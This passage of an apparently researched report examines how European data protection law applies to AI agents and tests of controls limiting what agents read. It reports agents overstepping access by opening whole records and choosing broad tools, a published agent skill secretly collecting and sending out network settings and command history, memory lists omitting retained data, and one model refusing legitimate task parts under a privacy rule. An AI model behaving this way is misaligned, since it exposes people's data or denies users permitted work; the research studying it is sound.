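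OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the parties filed the following month. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that the company agreed to keep preserving the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A copy of a conversation that a user in New York deleted in June 2025 could therefore remain in storage long after the order ended.

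The parties also argued about how many conversations the publishers could examine. OpenAI offered 20 million and the Times wanted 120 million, according to The Decoder. OpenAI estimated that preparing the smaller number would take about 12 weeks and the larger about 36. It also warned that keeping deleted conversations longer created new data breach risks. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026. These conversations took place before the preservation order, so they were not the chats that users had tried to delete in 2025. The list of court filings in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* shows that the lawsuit was still going on in October 2026.

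The order concerned ChatGPT in general, not agents specifically, but an agent's answers can contain other people's data. If Ben had sent a friend a long message and the friend had asked ChatGPT to summarise it, the output log would have included the summary. Ben could not have deleted it, and neither he nor his friend would have expected a copyright dispute to determine how long the summary was kept.

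A company can reduce this risk by recording less. For example, it can log that the agent opened Ben's ticket without copying the ticket's text. An auditor could still ask why the agent needed the ticket, and if a court later ordered the company to keep the log, the log would contain much less about Ben's health.

### Training on messages from people who never used the agent

The clearest case of reuse became public on 4 December 2026, in the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission leads the European Union's data protection supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It had spent several weeks questioning some of them about AI agents.

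Several of the companies had planned to train AI models on data from private messaging services, obtained when users interacted with an agent or a similar tool. After the regulator intervened, they committed not to train on private communications. The commission called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it did not comply with the GDPR, the European data protection law.

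Suppose Ben tells a friend in a private message that he has been off sick since March. The friend connects an agent to the messaging account to find the address of a restaurant. The agent reads messages to find it but changes none of them. Under the original plans, the company might then have used some of the data that passed through the agent to train a model for millions of other people. It is unclear whether that data would have included every message the agent opened or only those that appeared in its conversation with the friend.

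Ben, like Carol in the email example, didn't agree to any of this, and the regulator noted that people in his position probably don't know an agent is involved. The regulator reminded individuals of their right to opt out of AI training and encouraged users to look up each company's procedure. That advice does little to help someone who doesn't know which company's agent has read his messages.

The regulator also raised concerns about health data and other categories that European law gives extra protection. Several companies promised not to train on this data either, but discussions on this and other issues were continuing. The commission said it would monitor whether the companies kept their commitments and take further action if necessary.

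The statement does not name the companies or include their side. It also describes plans that the companies dropped, so it is not evidence that any of them trained a model on private messages. But it is unusually strong evidence of intent, because a regulator had questioned the companies directly and they changed their plans. Without that intervention, someone like Ben might never have found out, since a message used in training stays in the inbox and shows no sign that a company has copied it.

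Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes the commitments as applying in Europe, but private conversations often include people outside it. If Ben lives in Dublin and his friend in Boston connects the agent, both accounts hold the same messages, and the regulator did not explain whether the companies' commitments cover the copy in Boston.

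## How European data protection law treats reading, combining and keeping

In its December 2026 statement, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that training AI on people's private messages did not comply with the GDPR. The GDPR has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018 and covers personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the payroll example, the controller is the company, whatever software it uses. A company that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

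The GDPR makes no exception for read-only access. A company that gives an agent such access must be able to justify what the agent reads, combines and keeps.

### Reading counts as processing

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines processing as any operation on personal data, "whether or not by automated means". Its examples include retrieval and consultation as well as alteration and erasure. An agent retrieves personal data when it searches the support tickets, and consults that data when it opens Ben's ticket. Both count as processing even if no person sees the result and the agent doesn't understand what it reads. Posner's argument about machine reading therefore has little bearing on whether the law applies, though it might affect how seriously a regulator takes a particular case.

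Storing data can also interfere with privacy, even if nobody looks at it. In 2014 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications for at least six months. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Protection of personal data* (2024), a guide to its own rulings, the Court still found the interference with privacy particularly serious. One of its objections was that the directive treated all kinds of data alike, whether or not they were useful for fighting crime.

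The GDPR's definition of a data breach also covers reading. A breach is a security failure that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A company must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

An agent can read too much without causing a breach. If the company allowed it to open every ticket, no security measure failed when it opened Ben's, but the company may still have broken the law by allowing more reading than the task needed. The Copilot fault is harder to classify. Microsoft's defence that nobody saw information they weren't authorised to see is relevant to whether there was a breach, but it doesn't settle whether Copilot's use of the labelled emails was lawful.

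### The bank customer who asked who had read his records

The leading case on consultation concerns a Finnish bank. In 2014 J.M., an employee and customer of the bank, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer records several times in November and December 2013. The bank later dismissed him. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR took effect, he asked who had looked at the records, when and why.

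The bank refused to give names but explained the reason. J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname. The bank's auditors had wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor, because that could have been a conflict of interest. They had concluded that there was none.

In *Pankki S* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, nobody disputed that looking at the records was processing. The Court ruled that J.M. had a right to know when and why the records were consulted. A person can get the names of the employees who consulted them only if the names are essential for exercising his other rights, and even then the employees' own rights must be taken into account. J.M. doubted the bank's explanation but didn't claim that his colleagues had acted without instructions. The Court noted that he could complain to the regulator, which can demand whatever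 information it needs.

The Court also explained that access logs matter because they show how often and how intensively an organisation consulted someone's data, which helps the person check whether the stated purpose is believable. Suppose Ben asks the company about its agent and is told that it opened his ticket to find out who runs payroll. That explanation is plausible if the log shows that the agent opened the ticket once, on 3 June. If the log shows that it opened all 12 of his tickets, including one about a parking space, he has good reason to doubt the explanation.

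When an agent opens 5,000 records, hundreds of people may gain the right to ask such questions. The company can answer them only if its log connects each record to a task, though the log doesn't need to repeat what the record said. An entry such as "searched for 'payroll', 412 results" wouldn't show whether Ben's ticket was among the results.

The Court's reason for protecting names doesn't apply to software, which has no privacy of its own. The company might withhold the name of the employee who started the search, but it would have trouble using this ruling to hide that an agent read the data. If another firm hosts the model, that firm also receives the data, and people have a right to know the specific outside recipients.

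The ruling has two limits for someone in Ben's position. The bank already had logs, so the Court didn't have to decide whether every organisation must record every consultation. And J.M. asked because he had heard that colleagues were looking at his records, whereas Ben has no reason to suspect anything. The GDPR partly addresses the second problem by requiring organisations to tell people before using their data for a new purpose, but Ben would learn very little from a general notice that "we use AI tools to improve our services".

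### Reading for a new purpose

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars it from further processing the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. The company collected Ben's ticket to correct his pay. Finding out who runs the payroll system is a different purpose, but not necessarily an incompatible one. Unless Ben has consented or a specific law permits the new use, the company must consider the five factors listed in Article 6(4) to decide whether the new use is compatible.

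The result can differ for two parts of the same ticket:

| Factor | Ana's name as the person who replied | Ben's message about his sick pay |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both concern keeping payroll working | Weak, since his illness says nothing about who runs the system |
| Context of collection | Staff expect colleagues to know who handles payroll | Ben wrote to the payroll team about his own pay |
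| Nature of the data | Ordinary information about a job | Health data, which have extra protection |
| Possible consequences | Ana may get more questions | Colleagues or his manager may learn that he is ill |
| Safeguards | The agent records only her name and team | The company could hide the message, but then the agent wouldn't read it |

Reading Ana's name is very probably compatible, but reading Ben's message probably isn't, at least if the company could have hidden it from the agent. A regulator or national court could disagree, because the law doesn't set weights for the factors and allows other factors to be considered. The second factor resembles Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, because it depends on what people reasonably expect from their relationship with whoever holds the data.

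A manager's later question about who in payroll has been unreliable would be much harder to justify. It has almost no link to correcting anyone's pay, Ben would not expect it, and the answer could damage his career. The company could ask employees to agree to such uses, but European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because they may fear the consequences of refusing.

### Copying the data and keeping the copy

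A Hungarian case shows why a company needs to consider copying and keeping separately. In April 2018, after a server failure, the internet and television provider Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but did not delete the database. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed data about roughly 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi deleted the database and, two days after learning of the breach, reported it.

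The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, for keeping the data for nearly 18 months without a purpose. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the regulator found that Digi's failure to delete the database directly allowed the breach. Digi challenged the decision, and a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the rules.

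In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that purpose limitation did not forbid Digi from copying customer data for testing and repair if that purpose was compatible with the original one. Digi had collected the data to provide a service under contracts with its customers, and errors in the database could disrupt that service. Testing and repair were therefore specifically linked to the contracts, and customers could reasonably expect them. The Court left the final decision on compatibility to the Hungarian judges.

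Keeping the copy after the tests was a different matter, because the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) allows an organisation to keep identifiable data only for as long as its purposes require. Digi said it had forgotten to delete the database, but the Court considered this irrelevant. It also noted that processing that is initially lawful can become unlawful once the data are no longer necessary.

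A company could use the same reasoning to defend a temporary search index or knowledge graph that its agent builds to find system owners. That defence would be harder to make than Digi's if the index included Ben's message, because nothing in the case suggested that Digi's data were sensitive. Once the agent had finished the list, the company would need to delete the index or have another valid purpose for keeping it. The company could keep the list itself, with Ana's name and team, for as long as people needed it to find out who runs payroll.

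The rule also covers copies that nobody made deliberately. If an agent saves Ben's ticket in its memory by default, the company isn't excused because it didn't know about the setting. The experiments with commercial assistants found memory lists that left out some of what the assistants had kept, so a company may not be able to use such a list to prove that it has deleted everything.

### How much an agent may read

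Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. It applies even when the purpose is acceptable. The company may look for the owner of the payroll system, but it can't open every employee's calendar if the attendance lists from the maintenance meetings would identify the owner.

An exploring agent often can't tell whether it needs a record until it has read it. The law doesn't require the agent to know in advance, but it does affect the order of the search. Reading the titles of 400 tickets and opening the ten most promising ones is easier to defend than opening all 400. If those ten don't identify the owner, the agent has a better reason to look further. The data must also be "adequate", and an agent that reads too little may put the wrong team on the list.

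Combining data also needs a justification. The GDPR's definition of processing includes "alignment or combination", so joining Eva's calendar entry to her taxi receipt is a separate processing operation. Permission to see two records therefore doesn't automatically include permission to see what they reveal together, as it does under security labels. This partly addresses the aggregation problem, although a company still has to notice that its agent has combined the records.

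The Court applied these limits to Facebook in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority had barred Meta from linking users' Facebook accounts to data from its other services and from outside websites without their consent. The Court ruled that Meta's commercial interest could not justify such processing for personalised advertising without consent, because people who use a free social network cannot reasonably expect it.

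The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sexual orientation, religion, trade union membership and several other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Under the same judgment, if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A search that returns 412 complete tickets, one of which mentions sick leave, could therefore need an exception for all 412. Employers have exceptions for duties such as sick pay, but these seem unlikely to cover a search for system owners. A tool that returns only titles and the names of those who replied would largely avoid the problem.

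Regulators may be more lenient when sensitive data are collected by accident. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) covers private organisations that collect data from the internet, often on a large scale, to train generative models. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, suggests that an earlier ruling on search engines can be relevant when a developer collects sensitive data only incidentally and takes measures to prevent their collection and spread, though each case needs its own analysis.

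The draft explicitly excludes an organisation's own data, so it doesn't cover the payroll search. An employer might argue by analogy that its agent came across Ben's illness by accident. But the employer controls the ticket system and can restrict what the agent receives, whereas a developer can't redesign the websites it collects from. The analogy is probably stronger for an agent that researches the public web. The Board's consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

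In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems objected to advertising that seemed to draw on his sexual orientation, which he had mentioned at a public discussion but not on his Facebook profile. The Court ruled that data minimisation prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. It also ruled that his public remark did not authorise Meta to process other data about his orientation that it had collected elsewhere.

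The two features that the Court rejected in *Schrems* are also the easiest defaults for an agent, although an internal search differs from advertising in many ways and finding system owners is a more respectable purpose. An agent with access to a mailbox can usually search all of it, back to the first message, and it treats a note about a server and a note about a divorce as equally available.

American courts have also recognised that a collection can reveal more than its parts. In *Department of Justice v Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold its summary of a man's criminal record from journalists. The individual entries might be found in public courthouse files, but the court held that a computerised summary threatened his privacy more than records scattered across the country. In *Carpenter v United States* (2018), it ruled that police generally need a warrant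 to obtain a long history of someone's phone locations, in that case 127 days. These decisions concern what the government must release and what it may collect. Neither prevents a private employer from combining records it already holds, which is where the GDPR's rules matter most for Eva.

### Inferred facts and anonymous records

Eva's calendar, receipts and ticket don't mention an illness, but the extra protection for health data may still cover them, because the Court doesn't limit sensitive data to explicit statements. In a 2022 case from Lithuania (C-184/20), an ethics commission had published declarations of interests that named the spouses or partners of people who ran publicly funded bodies. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the Court held that publishing data from which readers could deduce it counts as processing sensitive data.

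An inference can fall under the prohibition even if it is uncertain or wrong. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is true, and whether or not the organisation was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), which concerned a pharmacy selling medicines through Amazon, the Court treated customers' orders as health data although a customer might have been buying for somebody else. By this reasoning, an agent's note that Eva is probably ill would be health data about her even if she takes the taxis to visit her father.

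Taken to its limit, this approach would make almost all personal data sensitive. A lunch order can suggest a religion, and a parking receipt can place someone outside a clinic. If every such record had full protection, an accounts department would struggle to process routine expenses. The Court hasn't settled how easy or likely an inference must be before the data behind it count as sensitive. In the Lithuanian case, readers needed only a partner's name, while the guess about Eva requires three records from different systems and some knowledge of Mill Street. Under a sensible reading, her taxi receipt would be ordinary data while accountants use it to repay the fare, but the agent's conclusion would be health data.

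Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view under the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report on agents, advises organisations to assess whether an agent could infer and use sensitive data, even if its purpose is unrelated to such data. If it could, the organisation needs a legal basis and a specific exception, and must make people aware of the possibility. Alternatively, it can consider technical measures that restrict the agent's ability to make and use such inferences.

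Eva also has rights over a saved guess, because personal data include information that results from processing other data, as the Court of Justice noted in the Finnish case. She can ask for a copy of what the agent wrote about her and have it corrected if it is wrong. But if the agent used a guess in an answer and didn't keep it after the session, she has nothing to request except any log of the answer.

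Anonymous records are a separate problem, because the GDPR doesn't apply to data that can't be connected to a person. The main recent ruling is *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

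The Court decided that coded data may be personal for one organisation but not for another. The Board could match the codes to names, so the comments remained personal data for the Board. They were also personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the people who wrote them. The Board still had to tell people at the start that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty depends on the Board's ability to identify them.

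The company's anonymous staff survey would probably be personal data for the company, because it also holds the staff directory and timesheets, which an agent can compare with the survey answers. Under the GDPR's preamble, identifiability depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost, the time they take and the available technology. When identification took a specialist several weeks, a company could plausibly call a detailed survey anonymous. That claim is much weaker now that Lermen and colleagues' agent can attempt it for a few dollars. As identification gets cheaper, the law therefore protects more data without any change in its wording.

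### People in someone else's inbox

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR doesn't apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". If Ben's friend reads his messages or searches them with a simple program on her own computer, she doesn't need a legal basis or a privacy notice.

The Court interprets this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer at a Swedish church had made a web page about her colleagues, which mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The Court ruled that the exemption did not cover a page anyone on the internet could read. It also held that the remark about the foot was health data, so Ben's sick leave certainly is health data too. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera also recorded the public street.

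A private search of one's own inbox looks much more like a household activity than either of these. But the exemption protects only the individual. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to organisations that provide the means for such activities. The company behind the friend's agent therefore can't rely on her exemption if it stores Ben's messages for its own purposes. Connecting an agent to a work mailbox as an employee is not a household activity, and the employer remains responsible.

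The provider's position is less clear when it processes the messages only to answer the friend's question. It may then be a processor, which acts on someone else's instructions, but the friend giving them is exempt from the law. Spain's data protection agency excludes domestic use from its guide to agents but notes that such use may still raise compliance questions.

Ben would struggle to use his rights against the provider in any case. The ICO says organisations must be open even with people they have no direct relationship with, and calls processing people's data without telling them "invisible processing". But to tell Ben that an agent had read his message, the provider would have to identify him and find his contact details, which could mean processing more of his data. The GDPR exempts organisations from informing people individually when this would be impossible or take disproportionate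 effort. The provider might then publish a general notice, which Ben would probably never see.

### Can an open-ended agent have a specific purpose?

Many people use agents to avoid planning a task in detail, but purpose limitation seems to require planning. The Court of Justice said in the Digi case that an organisation must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and state them clearly.

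This suggests that open-ended agents and purpose limitation are fundamentally mismatched. If the company defines the purpose narrowly, the agent can't follow an unexpected lead. If it defines the purpose as "answering employees' questions", almost any reading is relevant, so the rule restricts almost nothing. Some of the people and organisations the ICO consulted wanted agents to have wide access from the start, because more context helps an agent learn and personalise its results. They also warned that a lack of data and tools would significantly limit agents.

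The ICO replies that existing law still applies and that an organisation can specify a purpose for each stage of developing and using an agent. It warns against setting purposes broad enough to cover every possible operation, and against giving an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The report's summary lists agents connected to databases they don't need as an example of poor implementation.

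The Spanish regulator (AEPD)'s *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes an agent as a means of processing data that can take part in several kinds of processing. The purpose therefore belongs to the task rather than the agent. A general-purpose agent, like a member of staff, can have one narrow purpose when it looks for system owners and a different one when it books travel.

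This is a good answer for the payroll search. The law requires the company to specify why it is reading, not to list in advance every record the agent will open. The ICO has the stages of development and use in mind, but the company could also divide the search itself into stages. The agent would first look through the titles of tickets to find likely sources, then open a few of them to confirm who is responsible, and finally save only the system, the team and a contact. Each stage would have a purpose that somebody could check.

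The answer works less well for a personal assistant that is always on. Its user may want it to notice things she hasn't thought of, such as a friend's message that clashes with a work trip. There may be no separate task to attach a purpose to, only the general aim of being useful. Some people who spoke to the ICO proposed opening access gradually as a system proves that it works properly. That could limit the damage from mistakes, but good past performance doesn't show that the assistant needs another year of messages.

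Agent memory causes the same difficulty even in an office. A note the agent made while looking for system owners can appear in its answer to the manager's question about unreliable staff, although the two tasks have different purposes. The AEPD lists excessive retention and a lack of separation within an agent's memory among the threats from authorised processing, and classes prompt injection and illicit access to memory as threats from unauthorised processing. Its recommended measures include dividing memory into compartments, filtering it, setting strict retention periods and switching off storage.

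Inaccurate notes can also spread. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agent judges a prospective tenant's reliability from incorrect information. If the agent had drawn inferences from many sources, the original error would be hard to find and its effects hard to undo. People the ICO consulted expected a mistake in an agent's memory to affect many later decisions.

None of this is a tested set of rules. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the British regulator says its report is neither guidance nor a statement of formal regulatory expectations. The ICO also considers it unclear which technical measures will let agents achieve their goals while processing data appropriately. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* explains that the EDPB's draft on scraping covers how developers of general-purpose models can describe their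 legitimate interest before they know how people will use the models. Regulators may therefore accept some uncertainty about the final use, but a developer that trains a model is in a different position from an employer that already knows what it wants its agent to find.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The amendments postponing AI Act deadlines took effect in July 2026, but the proposed GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

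The Commission's most disputed proposal is a new Article 88c, which would expressly allow legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data for AI. An organisation can already process ordinary personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. AI developers often rely on this basis, though its use for training has been legally contested.

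The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, changed their position on this during 2026. Their draft of 15 April rejected the article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the decision as final. Five weeks later, a new draft suggested that developing and deploying AI could rely on legitimate interest, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*. The Council included this idea, now numbered Article 88bis, in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October.

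According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article covers the operation of AI systems as well as their development, so it would apply to the company's payroll agent. The change might be modest for the company, because it could probably already rely on legitimate interest for such a search. The article would matter more to someone like Ben if an AI developer wanted to train a model on his messages.

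The Austrian privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, strongly opposes the text. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, because the law would assume that a company's interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. This would apply even to people who have never been customers of an AI company, and to messages they wrote decades ago. Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The Council added references to people's right to object and organisations' duty to take suitable measures, but noyb replies that both would apply anyway.

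Whether noyb is right depends on whether the final wording keeps the balancing test. "Automatically lawful" would be an exaggeration if courts still had to weigh the interests in each case, but largely accurate if they had to presume that the company wins. KIberblick describes the article as allowing AI developers and operators to rely on the existing provision, which contains that test. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, Lexie White, a staff writer at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that member states also added clarifications about the legal basis and the need for safeguards.

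Even a generous legal basis would not by itself remove the GDPR's other limits, because the Court stressed in the Digi case that the regulation's principles all apply together. Unless the negotiators change those principles too, a company with a legitimate interest in running an agent would still need a compatible purpose, could read only what that purpose required, and would have to delete the data afterwards. The negotiators are also discussing the extra rules for sensitive data, and the Council's position would allow some use of such data in AI training with new safeguards.

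The Council did reject another of the Commission's proposals, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White explains that information would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the narrowing would be significant. Because the existing definition stays, so does the protection for records such as the anonymous staff survey, which an agent might be able to connect to names.

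In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the Council's position to be controversial. The European Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick. It must then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. The present GDPR applies until the amendments take effect.

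## Tests of rules that limit what agents read and keep

The GDPR requires a company to read only the personal data it needs and to delete it afterwards, but leaves the company to work out how to make an agent comply. Researchers have tried many methods, from adding one sentence to the agent's instructions to using software that checks a form before the agent sends it. Rules that restrict reading protect people most, because an agent can't leak or save data it never read, but they also carry the greatest risk that the agent will miss the answer it was asked to find.

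### Asking the agent to read less

The easiest rule to add is an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before a task begins. Zhang and colleagues tested one on five of the agents in *PrivacyPeek*. The share of cases in which a tool returned sensitive, out-of-scope data fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than half of the exposures remained for every agent. Claude's rate with the instruction was still higher than GPT-5.1's without it, so a company might prevent more exposures by changing the model than by rewriting the prompt.

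Warnings inside the data are even less dependable. Some of the secrets in the test carried a marker such as "confidential", with a note of who could read them. When Zhang and colleagues questioned the agents after the task, five of the ten disclosed marked secrets noticeably more often than unmarked ones, by up to 10.6 percentage points. The two groups contained different secrets, so the markers may not explain the whole gap. But a marker inside a document can't prevent an agent from reading it, because the agent has to open the document to see the marker.

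A label on a tool reaches the agent earlier. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added notes such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10" to tool descriptions. They reused the 544 tasks in which Yang, Bu and colleagues had offered agents three narrow tools and three broad ones. Each narrow tool failed on the first call and worked on the second, so no agent ever needed a broad tool. The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

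| What the model received | Used a broad tool before trying every narrow one | Used a broad tool at any point | Completed the task without a broad tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither labels nor an instruction | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the model often tried each narrow tool once and then used a broad one, although repeating a narrow call would have worked. The instruction told it to retry, which probably explains why the instruction helped more. Using the labels and the instruction together lowered the share of tasks completed by any means from 96.0% to 90.4%.

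Labels that gave a tool's typical response time didn't reduce the early use of broad tools in any of the eight models, so the effect depends on the label's content. But the experiment measured which tools agents chose, including some that edit data, so it doesn't show how much less private data an agent would read.

### Limiting what a tool can return

The agents in *PrivacyPeek* could request particular fields from a record, but some requested whole records anyway.

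A company can remove this choice by giving the agent a restricted view of the data, such as ticket titles and the names of those who replied. The agent then can't get Ben's message through that view, however it behaves. Zhang and colleagues recommend such controls but did not test them. They think the person responsible for the work, not the agent, should set the limits with a privacy reviewer or another expert.

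If the software works, the hidden fields stay hidden, so the main uncertainty is how much hiding them hurts the agent's work. Suppose payroll moved to another team last week, and the only evidence is a sentence in a message. An agent that can't read messages would list the wrong team. The company could estimate how often this happens by first running the search on 30 systems whose owners it already knows.

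### Access tied to a purpose

Purpose-based access makes data available only for certain tasks. For example, an agent could see who attended payroll maintenance meetings when looking for system owners, but not when booking travel. The system should take the purpose from the user's request or a list of approved tasks. The rule is weak if the agent can state its own purpose, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any request.

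In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. One skill's stated job was to graph the user's working sessions from local records, but it also contained instructions to collect the computer's network settings and command history and send them out.

When a skill contains a suspicious action, the researchers' software checks whether the user's request permits the action and whether the task fails without it. If either answer is no, the software rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when a request calls for it. Almost 10% of 68,312 published skills contained excessive actions. In a smaller test, 88.6% fewer excessive actions ran after the skills were rewritten, and all the evaluated tasks still succeeded.

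That figure covers reading as well as actions such as running commands and sending data. The method is also harder to apply to exploration. A tester can rerun a skill without one of its steps, but the payroll agent opens a ticket because nobody yet knows whether the list will be right without that ticket. The company might learn that Ben's ticket was unnecessary only after the agent had read it.

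### An instruction not to identify anyone

Once an agent has read two sets of records, a rule can still discourage it from connecting them. In the InferLink test by Ko and colleagues, one person appears in both a named table and an anonymous one. The researchers repeated the test with a privacy instruction in the system prompt. The table shows the average results for the three types of clue. Usefulness is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent completed the intended task.

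| Request | Model | Identified the person | With the instruction | Usefulness | With the instruction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry out an ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Carry out an ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Find a particular customer | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Find a particular customer | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.45 |

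In ordinary analysis, the instruction prevented most of Claude's accidental identifications and made its work only slightly worse. When the user named a customer, Claude became less than half as useful because it also refused legitimate parts of the task. GPT-5's usefulness fell much less, and it still identified almost nobody, so most of Claude's drop was probably avoidable.

This instruction worked much better than the one in *PrivacyPeek*, perhaps because "do not identify anyone" is easier to apply than a rule about which data a task needs. But it wouldn't stop the agent from guessing that Eva is ill. Her calendar, receipts and ticket already have her name on them, so the agent wouldn't need to identify anyone.

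### Rewriting tool calls and training against leaks

In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) built software that removes unnecessary details from each of an agent's tool calls before the tool receives it. In their example, a user asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The agent sends the hospital's name and address to a weather service that needs only the city. The software detects the sensitive details, checks the tool's specification for what it requires, and changes the location to "New York, NY". In other calls it may delete an optional field, insert a made-up value or shorten a postcode.

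In 307 calls made by three older models, the software reduced a score for unnecessary sensitive data by 81% to 92%. The score gives more weight to sensitive details and to recipients that the user has less reason to trust. Li and Xu also report that all the rewritten calls were valid, meaning only that they still contained the fields each tool required. When the researchers ran 20 tasks to the end with simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests, and the software had removed a necessary address from each.

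The software's standard version recognised only about 44% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. An optional language tool raised this to 74%. Because the score counts only the details that the software detects, the true reduction is smaller than the reported one. In a separate test, the software made unnecessary changes in two of 20 harmless scenarios.

Gurung and colleagues trained the agent itself to write less revealing searches. They rewarded Qwen3-4B for finding the right documents and penalised it when a classifier judged that its searches revealed a private fact, either alone or together with earlier ones. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and the share completed rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for success alone had achieved 59.3% completion, so adding the privacy penalty lowered it by only 1.2 percentage points.

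The trained agent made more web searches than the original, 5.1 per task instead of 3.8, but named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%. Combining training with the removal of every name from the searches cut leaks to 1.1%, but completed tasks fell to 52.6%. With a privacy instruction and no training, the agent still leaked information in 25.5% of tasks, and the instruction worked mainly by making it search less.

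The same model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, supplied the judgments for training and scored the results, which could have biased the scores. When Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in the training, scored a sample of 100 tasks, the measured leak rate still fell from 52.0% to 14.3%. The improvement therefore seems real, although the remaining leak rate may be about twice what StepFun's scores suggest. Gurung and colleagues trained only models with up to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, but it could still filter names out of searches.

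### Checking a form before it goes out

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in web forms. The user gives the agent a summary with everything it needs except one required item, such as the order number for a product return. The agent can find the missing item in the user's account, where it may also come across payment details and family contacts. The form also has optional fields, with text suggesting that extra information would help.

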